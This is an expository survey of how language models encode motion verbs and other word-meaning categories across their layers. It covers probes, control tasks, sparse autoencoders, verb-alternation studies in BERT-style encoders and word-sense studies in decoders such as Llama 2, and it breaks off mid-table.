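# How Language Models Represent Motion and Other Categories of Word Meaning Across Their Layers

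## Word categories, layers and the ways of measuring them

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or Google's BERT turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises the vector in a series of steps before it predicts a word. Verbs such as "run", "arrive" and "travel" all describe a change of place. Words that share a component of meaning like this form a lexical semantic category. Researchers who study the insides of language models ask whether the vectors reflect such categories, and at which step. The answer depends on which words count as members, which vectors a researcher inspects, and what counts as finding the category in them. Researchers use the word "represented" for several different claims about this last point.

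Motion is a convenient example because linguists have studied it for decades and compiled lists of motion verbs. However, few studies of language models focus on motion, so much of the evidence concerns other word categories and applies to motion only by analogy.

### Motion verbs

Levin's *English Verb Classes and Alternations* (1993) sorts over 3,000 English verbs by shared meaning and behaviour, on the hypothesis that a verb's meaning influences which sentences it can appear in. For example, "Tracy ran into the room" can mean that she got there by running, but "Tracy shouted into the room" cannot mean that she got there by shouting. Similarly, "Tracy shouted a warning" is acceptable, but "Tracy ran a warning" is not. Verbs that behave like "run" in such tests make up the class of manner-of-motion verbs. Verbs of directed motion, such as "come" and "arrive", form a separate class.

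It is less clear how wide a class should be. Levin (2010), in *What is the best grain-size for defining verb classes?*, places "run" in groups of three sizes. It is a manner verb, like "scribble" and "whisper", and more narrowly a manner-of-motion verb, like "crawl" and "swim". It also belongs to a small set of verbs for movements that usually take someone somewhere. "John walked in the room" can mean that he went into it, while "John danced in the room" hardly can. Levin also describes how the linguist Boas compared sixteen verbs of self-propelled motion on seven grammatical properties. "Walk" had all seven, and the group around "stagger" had only two. According to Levin, all of these sizes matter to English grammar, so a model trained on English text could have learned any of them.

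If the vectors for "run", "walk" and "crawl" differ from those for "believe" and "own", the reason may be motion, but it may also be manner, since the first three verbs all describe a bodily way of acting. Adding "mutter" and "scribble", which have manner without motion, and "arrive", which has motion without manner, would help separate the two explanations.

The distinction between manner and path goes back to Leonard Talmy. In *Lexicalization Patterns*, Talmy (2000) analyses a motion event into a Figure that moves or stays put, a Ground that serves as its reference point, the Path that the Figure follows or the site it occupies, and Motion, the fact of moving or being located. In "The pencil rolled off the table", the pencil is the Figure, the table is the Ground, "off" gives the Path, and "rolled" expresses both Motion and Manner. English typically uses manner verbs like "roll" and "crawl".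 Spanish typically uses path verbs, the equivalents of "enter", and expresses manner in an optional extra word, so that a bottle "enters the cave floating". English does have path verbs, but Talmy points out that it borrowed most of them from Romance languages and that many are not the most colloquial choice. A model might therefore separate "enter" and "ascend" from "crawl" and "walk" only because the path verbs occur in more formal prose.

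The distinction between manner and path can also be drawn more formally. In *Generating Simulations of Motion Events from Verbal Descriptions*, Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2016) treat rolling as a repeated change of location. They treat entering a room as the same repeated change with a test added, so that the event is complete once the moving thing is in the room. They also observe that the manner–path split matches differences in how verbs behave in large collections of text, whereas many finer distinctions in linguistic theory have no observable counterpart there. The split is therefore a reasonable thing to look for in a system that learns from text alone.

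VerbNet, an online verb lexicon at the University of Colorado, has entries for both kinds. Its *run-51.3.2* class includes "crawl", "walk", "travel" and "journey", and its *escape-51.1* class includes "arrive", "go", "enter", "leave" and "cross". "Climb" appears in both. The two entries share a formal component, motion(during(E), Theme), which means that something is in motion during the event. This is the whole analysis of "The horse jumped", but the analysis of "The prisoners advanced" also includes where the prisoners were at the start, on the way and at the end. Sources also differ on what counts as motion. Talmy's Motion events include a pencil lying on a table but exclude turning on the spot, while VerbNet's *roll-51.3.1* puts "rotate" and "spin" in the same class as "slide" and "move".

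WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words into sets of synonyms, is a coarser alternative. WordNet's *lexnames* lists the 45 files that hold these sets. One of them, verb.motion, covers "verbs of walking, flying, swimming" and includes both manner and path verbs. Nouns are in separate files for acts, man-made objects, locations and so on.

That last detail matters because motion is easy to confuse with travel. Motion, in the sense used here, is a component of verb meaning, while travel is a topic. Its vocabulary includes nouns such as "trip", "airport" and "luggage", which a dictionary organised like WordNet spreads across several files. A football report contains plenty of motion but little travel, and a page on visa rules may contain plenty of travel but little motion. Verbs like "fly" and "journey" fit both categories, so they are poor test words for telling them apart. "Airport"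 and "crawl" are better test words, because a quantity inside a model that is high on "airport" and low on "crawl" tracks travel.

### Words, senses and occurrences

"Run" describes motion in "run a mile" and management in "run a company". In "prices ran up" it describes an increase, and whether that counts as motion depends on how much metaphor the category includes. Dictionaries separate such uses into senses. In WordNet, a word has one sense for each synonym set it appears in. VerbNet's class of running verbs includes only the WordNet senses of "run" numbered 1, 2, 26 and 29, so WordNet must list at least 29 senses of the verb, most of which fall outside the class.

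An occurrence is one appearance of a word in a text. Language models compute a vector for each occurrence, dictionaries classify senses, and most experimenters start from a list of words. Because a word can have several senses, a category assigned to the word may be wrong for some of its occurrences. An experimenter who labels every "run" in a text collection as a motion verb will mislabel uses such as "run a company" and "prices run high", and may then attribute the disagreement to an error by the model. Conversely, a model might treat "run" as a motion verb everywhere, and a test set containing only sentences about people running would not reveal it.

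### "She walked home" in a decoder model

Decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right and predict the next piece of text. Encoder models such as BERT use the text on both sides of a word. GPT-2 small is a manageable example of a decoder, with twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "She walked home" yields three. A rare verb like "skedaddle" comes out in several pieces, which leaves the experimenter to decide whose vector stands for the verb. For each token the model then looks up one vector in a table and adds another that encodes the token's position:

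x₀ = E(token) + P(position)

Twelve layers follow. Each consists of an attention block, which brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

x_after = x_before + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Depth means position in the sequence of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

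At the input to the first layer, the vector for "walked" reflects only the token and its position. (In Llama it reflects only the token, because position enters later, inside the attention blocks.) If motion verbs already stand out at this point, the grouping comes from their entries in the lookup table. The table cannot separate a word's senses, because "run" has the same entry in every context. The input is therefore a useful baseline, since any effect of context must appear after this point. Papers number the layers differently, so "layer 0" can mean either this input or the output of the first layer.

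Attention then begins to add context. The vector for "walked" can take in information from "She" but not from "home", which comes after it. The vector for "home" can draw on all three tokens, so it may come to reflect motion even though "home" is not a motion verb. The model uses the final vector at "walked" to predict the next token, perhaps "to", "away" or "home", which is a different task from storing what "walked" means.

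A decoder processes text from left to right, so a fair test can't expect it to use words that come later. If one text opens with "Run a mile" and another with "Run a company", the vectors at "Run" are identical at every layer, because the words that distinguish the senses have not appeared yet. In "prices ran up", the word "prices" gives the decoder a clue before the verb. An encoder like BERT can use the clues in all three phrases. A decoder that fails to separate the senses at the verb may therefore still separate them one or two tokens later.

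### Probes, control tasks and selectivity

The oldest way to look for a category in these vectors is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that takes a model's internal vector as input and predicts a property. A linear probe for motion has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant:

p(motion) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. The experimenter keeps the language model fixed, collects vectors for motion verbs and other verbs at one layer, fits w and b, and measures accuracy on examples the probe has not seen. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

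A high probe score is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space of 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any division of up to 769 points, unless the points are arranged in a special way. A probe trained on 200 verbs should therefore fit those verbs perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Testing it on new sentences that contain the same verbs does not fully solve this, since the probe may have memorised that "run" and "walk" belong on one side and "eat" on the other.

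A control task measures how much of the score comes from such memorising. The experimenter labels each verb by coin toss, uses that label for every occurrence of the verb, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the score on the real labels minus the score on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95% on motion and 90% on the control task. Its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its success reflects its own capacity to memorise a word list. A second probe that scores 88% and 55% has a selectivity of 33 points, so its result is stronger evidence that the model represents motion, despite its lower accuracy on the real labels. Some researchers shuffle the real labels instead of tossing coins.

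Another safeguard is to hold out whole verbs. If the probe groups "trudge" with "walk" without having seen "trudge" in training, it is using something the two vectors share. That could still be physical effort, or a tendency to take human subjects, rather than motion. Selectivity doesn't rule this out, because the arbitrary labels used to measure it have no such correlates for a probe to exploit. Only the choice of comparison words can separate motion from the properties that usually go with it.

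### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the experimenter to choose a category in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to express a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. The experimenter then checks whether any of those directions corresponds to motion.

Single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more properties in a vector than the vector has dimensions by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few properties are present at once.

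An SAE tries to undo the packing. For a vector x, its encoder computes one number per feature:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1 in the same space as x, and b is a constant vector. The number f_i is the feature's activation strength on that token. If b_i is −4 and w_i · x is 5 on "crawled" and 3.5 on "mumbled", then f_i is 1 on "crawled" and 0 on "mumbled". (Bricken and colleagues subtract a constant vector from x before encoding, which is equivalent if b_i is adjusted to match.)

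The first half of this resembles a linear probe, with weights, a constant and a simple function on top. The training differs. Nobody supplies labels, and the SAE instead learns to keep two quantities small at once:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises every active feature, so the SAE learns to use few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Fixing the length of d_i prevents the network from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

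Bricken and colleagues applied this to a model with a single layer, whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. The same equations also apply to the residual stream of a deeper model, where x is the vector of one token at one layer. Usually each layer gets its own SAE with its own features, so feature 1,000 at one layer has no relation to feature 1,000 at the next.

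Features come without names, so researchers have to label them. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which is to collect passages on which a feature fires and ask a language model what they have in common. A label such as "movement" is therefore a guess from a sample, and it may not distinguish motion from travel. The paper maps 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and many of these features concern programming. Hussein, Raval and colleagues think this probably reflects the training data, which suggests that how finely an SAE divides a subject depends partly on how much text about it the model and the SAE have processed.

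It remains an open question whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic, although finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE is working and did not find one that satisfied them.

### What "represented" can mean

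With these tools in hand, the sentence "layer 6 represents motion" can make at least three different claims.

The claim that layer 6 represents motion may mean that the vectors at that layer contain enough information to tell motion verbs from other verbs. The evidence for this is a probe that succeeds on verbs it has not seen, scores clearly higher than it does on its control task, and still succeeds when the comparison words are well chosen. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

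Saying that a model represents motion may mean that one of its features stands for motion. Such a feature should fire on most occurrences of motion verbs, including path verbs and rare verbs, and most of the tokens on which it fires should be motion verbs used in a motion sense. A feature for walking and running fails the first test because it misses other motion verbs, while a feature for physical activity in general fails the second because it also fires on many other words. Bricken and colleagues ask that a feature's description make sense on a diverse set of texts, potentially including artificial ones written to test it, so checking only the few texts on which the feature fires most strongly is far from enough.

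Or it may mean that the model uses the category, so that its predictions after a motion verb depend on this information. Probe scores and firing patterns cannot establish this, because they are only observations of the vectors. It has to be tested with causal interventions, in which a researcher alters the vector and checks whether the output changes as expected for that category. SAEs suit this test because they are trained without regard to a feature's effect on the model's output, so that effect can be used as a separate check. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger algorithms partly because they feared that stronger ones would recover features the model itself cannot access.

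The claims are logically independent. A probe can read out motion by adding up thirty narrow features, such as one for flying and one for falling, even if none of them represents the whole category. A feature can track motion verbs almost perfectly and have no effect on any later layer. A model can also use motion without a feature dedicated to it, for instance when it predicts "into" or "towards" after many different verbs. Finally, a larger activation f_i need not mean that a word is a better example of the category.

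## Verb classes in BERT and related models

Early layer-by-layer studies of verb classes used BERT and closely related encoder models, whereas researchers now usually study text-generating decoders. The early studies examined properties that some motion verbs share with many other verbs, such as the ability to appear in a certain pair of sentence patterns, but none targeted motion itself.

### What an alternation is

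"The ball rolled" and "She rolled the ball" can describe the same movement, but only the second mentions a cause, which is its subject. Linguists call the first pattern the inchoative frame and the second the causative frame. Verbs that fit both, such as "roll", "drop" and "melt", take part in the causative–inchoative alternation. "Cut" and "arrive" do not, because English speakers don't say "The loaf cut" or "She arrived the train". The alternation therefore groups the motion verb "roll" with "melt", which does not describe motion, and separates it from "arrive", another motion verb.

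In *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) built two datasets from five of Levin's alternations. LaVA lists about 515 verbs and the frames each one fits. FAVA contains nearly 10,000 acceptable and unacceptable sentences, such as "poured water into the bowl" and "poured the bowl with water".

These classes are defined by sentence patterns, and only some contain motion verbs. Verbs that fit the pattern of "There arrived a ship" include verbs of directed motion, manner of motion, and existence, like "remain". Spray–load verbs describe putting things in places or covering things, dative verbs describe a transfer of possession, and understood-object verbs describe movements of body parts, such as clapping. A probe can predict all these patterns without using motion as a category.

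### Frames and layers in four encoders

*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) applied both datasets to BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. All four have twelve layers and 768 numbers per vector, but their training differs. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa use variations on this method. ELECTRA learns to spot where another network has replaced words with plausible alternatives.

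In the word-level task, a linear probe predicts from a verb's vector whether the verb fits a given frame. Yi and colleagues split the verbs into four groups, trained the probe on three and tested it on the fourth, so every test verb was new to it. For layers 1 to 12, they averaged each verb's vectors over the acceptable FAVA sentences that contain it. For layer 0, they used the model's lookup table alone.

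Accuracy is misleading here because the classes are so lopsided. Only 11 of 514 verbs fit the frame of "She blinked", so a probe that rejects every verb would be right 98% of the time. Yi and colleagues therefore rely on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives (TP, FP) and negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

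A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that rejects every verb scores 0.

| Frame | Verbs that fit / do not fit | Static vectors, MCC | BERT, MCC | Best layer in BERT, DeBERTa, ELECTRA, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball rolled | 73 / 144 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 11, 11, 5, 7 |
| She sent a parcel to Ravi | 65 / 377 | 0.320 | 0.954 | 8, 12, 11, 9 |
| She sent Ravi a parcel | 74 / 442 | 0.482 | 0.976 | 10, 10, 12, 9 |
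| He loaded the van with boxes | 101 / 242 | 0.645 | 0.972 | 10, 12, 8, 10 |
| He loaded boxes onto the van | 86 / 257 | 0.253 | 0.969 | 10, 12, 9, 11 |
| There arrived a ship | 50 / 192 | 0.459 | 1.000 | 9, 7, 10, 10 |
| She blinked her eyes | 84 / 419 | – | 0.868 | 6, 12, 5, 11 |
| She blinked | 11 / 503 | – | 0.850 | 7, 10, 11, 8 |

Two more frames, including "She rolled the ball" (124 verbs), have no counterexamples in the data, so they can't be used as tests. The table omits the static scores for its last two frames because Yi and colleagues report that the earlier study swapped those two frames' counts.

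The static scores come from Kann and colleagues, whose vectors represent a verb the same way in every sentence. BERT scores much higher, but the comparison is uneven because Kann and colleagues trained their vectors on only 100 million words, to stay close to what a child hears, and fitted their classifier on half of the verbs rather than three quarters. Each encoder's own lookup table is a fairer baseline. It did only modestly better than the older vectors, so most of the gain comes from context.

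All 32 best layers in the table lie between 5 and 12, and the average over frames is clearly higher in the middle and upper layers than in the lower ones. But the best layer for a single frame can vary between models. For "The ball rolled", the frame closest to motion, it is layer 5 in ELECTRA and layer 11 in BERT.

The way Yi and colleagues built the verb vectors makes both the high scores and their rise with depth harder to interpret. In FAVA's acceptable sentences, "spray" occurs in both of its patterns, while "pour" occurs in only one. From layer 1 upwards, the averaged vectors reflect the words around the verb, so a probe may partly detect which patterns a verb had in FAVA rather than what the model had already learned about it. Yi and colleagues saw this risk, added the unacceptable sentences in preliminary runs, and found negligible differences, which rules out the most direct form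 of the problem. However, dative verbs would still occur mostly in dative sentences, which could help a probe distinguish them from the hundreds of verbs that belong to other alternations. Vectors in the lookup table don't depend on the surrounding words, so this kind of leak would raise scores only from layer 1 upwards, which is where they do rise.

Yi and colleagues also ran a control task, though only for BERT and the frame of "loaded the van with boxes". The linear probe scored 98.5% on the real labels and 56.5% on random ones. The second score is close to what guessing would give, because no probe can predict a random label for a verb it has never seen. The control task therefore adds little to what testing on held-out verbs already shows, and it cannot detect the leak.

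The sentence-level task is stricter in this respect. The probe receives the average of all the word vectors in a FAVA sentence and must distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, which often contain nearly the same words. Kann and colleagues had grouped verbs with similar behaviour and assigned each whole group to either training or testing, so a probe could not succeed by recognising particular verbs.

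Scores were lower and the models differed more. On all alternations combined, ELECTRA reached an MCC of 0.818, DeBERTa 0.653, BERT 0.642 and RoBERTa 0.496, compared with 0.290 for the older sentence vectors. ELECTRA may have scored highest because it was trained to detect swapped words, a task similar to detecting unacceptable sentences. On the causative–inchoative sentences, the four models scored between 0.725 and 0.864.

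Performance again rose from layers 1–4 to layers 5–9, and in ELECTRA it kept rising after that. But RoBERTa did best on dative sentences at layer 2, and both RoBERTa and DeBERTa did best on the body-movement sentences at layer 1. Yi and colleagues picked each best layer by its test score, which slightly inflates the reported scores.

### Causative verbs and the 10% of neurons

Unlike "The ball rolled", "She rolled the ball" also conveys that someone caused the event. In *Implicit representations of event properties within contextual language models*, Seyffarth, Samih and colleagues (2021) looked for this property, causativity, in BERT, in a compressed six-layer version called DistilBERT, and in XLNet, a model of BERT's size with a different training method. They took 2,157 verbs from VerbNet that are always causative in simple transitive sentences, like "surprise", and 617 that never are,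 like "contain". They added alternating verbs such as "open" and collected three sets of 50,000 sentences from the web.

BERT was 95% accurate on five-token transitive sentences, 89% on longer ones and 85% on a mixed set that included alternating verbs. Guessing would give 50%. Some test verbs also appeared in the training sentences, so memorisation may have raised these scores.

Verbs that alternate, as in "She rolled the ball" and "The ball rolled", are the strongest test because a probe can't classify their uses by memorizing the verb. BERT's probe was right 90% of the time on causative uses like "He opened the pack", but only 53% of the time on non-causative uses like "The main console opens", where the probes for the other two models fell below 50%. Seyffarth and colleagues suggest that a lack of examples may explain the low accuracy, since the test set contained only a handful of intransitive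 sentences with "open" or "close". They also found many wrong labels in their data and think the true accuracy is probably higher overall.

Accuracy was highest in the upper layers, with a slight drop at the last one. The trend resembles the one in the study by Yi and colleagues, but Seyffarth and colleagues probed different vectors. They used a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, rather than the verb, after further training the models to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In BERT the marker's input vector is the same for every sentence, so accuracy has to start at chance and can rise only as attention brings in information from the words. The curve may therefore show when information about causativity reaches the marker, which could be several layers after it is available at the verb. The sentiment training may also have altered the upper layers.

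The study's best-known result is that a probe does about as well with roughly 10% of the neurons as with all of them. Seyffarth and colleagues ranked the neurons in all of BERT's layers by their weight in a probe that penalises large weights, kept the top 1,000 of 9,984 and trained a new probe on those. Accuracy on the mixed set rose slightly, from 85.3% to 86.5%, and randomly chosen neurons did substantially worse. For XLNet, 3% of the neurons were enough on the easiest dataset.

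The thousand selected neurons are not a small causativity module. They outnumber the 768 neurons in an entire layer, and they are spread across many layers, with more of them in the upper layers. Other neurons may carry the same information, and nobody tested whether switching off the selected ones changes how BERT handles causative verbs.

### Phrasal verbs and the Generalized Discrimination Value

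*Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models* (Kissane, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) compares phrasal verbs like "give up" with prepositional verbs like "look at", and finds the peak in the middle layers of BERT. Grammatically, the object can come before the particle of a phrasal verb ("turn the light off") but not before the preposition of a prepositional verb ("look the painting at"). Some of the verbs, such as "go into", can describe motion, but most do not.

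Two probes, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, were trained on the vector of the verb itself ("give" in "give up"). Accuracy peaked at 99%, at layer 6 for the logistic regression and layer 8 for the support vector machine. When trained on the average of the vectors in each sentence instead, the logistic regression reached 85% in the middle layers and dropped to 69% in the last two.

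The dataset has over 5,000 sentences but only 33 verbs for training and nine others for testing. At the input, the vector for "give" cannot yet reflect the word "up", but the logistic regression still scored 87%, so it must have used the identity of the verbs. Three of the nine test verbs, "look after", "get over" and "take up", begin with a word that also occurs in training, mostly or always in the same class. The support vector machine scored only 63% on the same input vectors. Such a large gap between two similar probes suggests that results from nine verbs can be very unstable.

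Kissane and colleagues then applied a geometric measure, the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which needs no trained probe. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, devised it to compare how well classes separate in the layers of a neural network. The first step puts every dimension on the same scale, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

s = ½ (x − μ) / σ

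The second step compares the average distance between points of the same class with the average distance between points of different classes, where D is the number of dimensions:

GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

If the classes overlap completely, the two averages are equal and the GDV is 0. A value of −1 indicates very strong separation. In an example by Schilling and colleagues, two tight clouds of points in a plane have a GDV of −0.72, and two wide, overlapping clouds with the same centres as the tight ones have a GDV of −0.14.

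For the verb vectors, the GDV started at about 0 and was strongest at layer 3, where it reached only −0.049 and probe accuracy was still far from its peak. The GDV did not correlate significantly with accuracy across layers. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of verb may not be linearly separable, meaning that no flat boundary divides them, and that the probes succeeded because they can detect non-linear distinctions.

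This reading is mistaken because both probes are linear. A linear boundary fitted on other verbs classified 99% of the test sentences correctly, so the classes in this sample are very nearly linearly separable at those layers.

A simpler explanation for the weak GDV is that only a small share of BERT's 768 numbers separate the two classes. If one number were always high for phrasal verbs and low for prepositional ones, while the other 767 varied at random, a linear probe could use that one number and be right every time. The GDV would still be only about −0.001, because a single number hardly affects a distance computed from 768. By the same arithmetic, the GDV would be roughly −0.049 if 53 numbers separated the classes perfectly and the remaining 715 not at all.

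Schilling and colleagues' own tests support this. They applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets and saw the GDV shift by up to about 0.1 in either direction, when its average was only −0.115. A reversible linear transformation cannot change whether a flat boundary separates the classes, so the GDV must measure something else, namely how compact the classes are and how much they overlap when all dimensions count equally. A value near zero means that most of the variation between vectors has other causes, such as the particular verb or the subject of the sentence. A non-linear distinction is more plausible in the sentence averages, where the linear probes reached only 85%. Showing this would require a non-linear probe that clearly outperforms the linear ones on new verbs, and Kissane and colleagues did not train one.

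### What later work has changed

The results from 2021 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern small encoders and show what a probe can extract. Yi and colleagues recommended also comparing a model's preferences between paired sentences, and removing a property from the vectors to see whether the model depends on it.

Later studies have mostly examined models' behaviour. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) compares 12 dative verbs that alternate in English with 14 that do not, all of which occur in only one frame in the models' searchable training text. The models were more likely to accept the unseen frame for the verbs that alternate. Memory of the verb in that frame can't explain this, although subtler cues in the surrounding words might.

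*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles instead of single sentences. A model is given seven sentences that follow a pattern and has to choose the eighth. One set of puzzles uses manner-of-motion verbs like "roll". The sequence includes "The man rolled the dice" and "The dice rolled in the cup", then a sentence about an explorer rolling a mat, and the correct ending has the mat rolling. Another set uses verbs like "paint", where the subject of the short version is still the person acting ("The artist paints"), so counting the nouns around the verb is not enough to find the answer. Merlo and colleagues report good performance across their puzzles, even from simple systems built on language-model vectors. The "roll" puzzles still test a sentence pattern, and motion is used only to select the verbs.

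Representing which frames a verb fits is also different from representing what the choice of frame implies. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he did something unusual, whereas "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brakes. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tests this contrast with 15 verbs, including "move", "roll" and "sink", on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models failed to detect the difference. A model could fail in this way even if a probe scored 0.95 on the frame of "The ball rolled".

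## Word identity and word sense in text-generating models

The idea that word meaning sits in a model's lower layers predates most research on decoders. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) tested it on twelve-layer BERT models for six languages. They ran each word through a model in up to 100 sentences and averaged the resulting vectors, which removes most of what any single sentence contributes, including the sense in which it uses the word. They then tested how well the averaged vectors could be used to predict human ratings of word similarity, solve analogies and match words with their translations.

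In English, the correlation with the similarity ratings was 0.503 for the lookup table, peaked at 0.513 in layer 1 and fell to 0.361 by layer 9. On every task with layer-by-layer results, the best single layer was one of the first five, but averaging several lower layers worked better. In finding Finnish translations of English words, the best single layer scored 0.369, while an average of everything up to layer 8 scored 0.503. This suggests that BERT's knowledge of words is spread over several layers.

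That earlier work studied encoders, and vectors averaged over many sentences cannot show where a model separates one sense of a word from another. Later studies of decoders have treated word identity and word sense as separate questions.

### Same sense or different sense?

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, looked for word senses in a 32-layer version of Llama 2. They used the Word in Context benchmark, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in a sentence about a river and a sentence about savings. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people score about 80%.

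Liu and colleagues did not train a probe. For each pair they took the vectors at the shared word, a and b, from the same layer and computed their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A pair counts as "same sense" if its similarity exceeds a threshold. Similarities are higher in some layers than in others, so Liu and colleagues used 638 pairs to choose a separate threshold for each layer, then measured accuracy on another 1,400.

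The vectors in a language model tend to point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by standardising the vectors across the sample, which raised the best scores by 1.6 to 3.6 points and moved the best layer for ordinary sentences from 6 to 11. The depth at which a study finds word senses can therefore depend on how the researchers prepare the vectors.

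A decoder also can't use the later word "river" when it processes "bank" in "the bank of the river". Liu and colleagues tried two workarounds. In the first, they entered the sentence twice, as "the bank of the river the bank of the river", and took the vector at the second "bank", which has a complete copy of the sentence to its left. In the second, they quoted the sentence in a prompt, asked for the meaning of "bank" in one word, and took the vector at the final colon, just before the model's answer.

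| Input | Vector taken from | Best layer | All words, % | Nouns, % | Verbs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | the word | 11 of 32 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | the word in the second copy | 8 of 32 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2, prompt | the final colon | 21 of 32 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 |
| BERT-large, sentence once | the word | 22 of 24 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

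Verbs gained the most from the extra context. About 19% of the target verbs open their sentence, compared with 14% of the nouns, and Llama 2 has no context for an opening word when the input contains the sentence only once.

Llama 2's accuracy rose through the lower layers and then declined, but stayed above chance through the final layer, whether the sentence was given once or twice. BERT-large was most accurate near its top layer. A score of 68% on 1,400 pairs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the exact position of the peak.

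### The current word and the next one

Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's lower layers encode the meaning of the current word and its higher layers serve prediction. This is plausible given how Llama 2's training differs from BERT's. BERT is trained to restore a hidden word, so it builds its prediction at that word's position. Llama 2 is a decoder, trained to predict the next word, so it has to turn the vector at "bank" into a prediction of whatever follows "bank".

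To test this, they returned to the doubled sentence and took the vector one token earlier, at the "the" before the second "bank". By then the model has processed the whole sentence once and can predict that "bank" comes next. In deeper layers, the vector at "the" got steadily better at showing whether "bank" had the same sense in both sentences, while the vector at "bank" got worse after its early peak. This fits the idea that upper layers are preparing the next word. However, the vector at "the" can also draw on "river" in the first copy, so it may simply come to reflect what the sentence is about. Taking the vector from some other token in the second copy would help separate these explanations.

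It is also unclear whether the sense fades in the upper layers or only becomes harder to detect with cosine similarity. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words like "bank" and "mouse" in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. In all three, the vectors for the same word in two contexts were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones. Scott and colleagues also computed next-token predictions at every layer by applying the model's output step early, and these predictions differed most in the final layers. Two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still produce very different predictions if the small remaining difference strongly affects the output, so a drop in cosine-based accuracy doesn't show that the model has discarded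 the sense.

Scott and colleagues also moved the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. They report that vectors from late layers determine the output. This is partly true by construction, because the model predicts each next token from the last layer's vector at the current token.

Their sentences are a bigger problem. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The clearest clues, "river" and "deposit", come after "bank", so the two vectors at "bank" differ mostly because the openings "The" and "I need to go to the" differ. Scott and colleagues screened the pairs for different predictions, but this does not solve the problem, since those openings would lead to different continuations whatever the sense. In another example, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing",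 a decoder's vectors at "bank" are identical, so exchanging them would change nothing. The gap between similarity and prediction is a good reason to be cautious about cosine similarity, but it is weaker evidence about where decoders separate senses.

### How long a word stays recognisable

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied how deep in a model a probe can still identify the word a vector belongs to. They tested 25 models, from BERT to decoders with around 8 billion parameters, in six languages. One probe predicted the lexeme, meaning the word without its grammatical ending, so "walk" and "walked" share a label. Another predicted the inflection, such as plural or past tense, so "walked" and "jumped" share a label. The English data contain 54,816 words, with 7,848 lexemes and eight kinds of inflection. When a model split a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani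 used the last token's vector.

The linear probes produced these accuracies in English, in percent:

| Model | Property | Input | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 small | Lexeme | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lexeme | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
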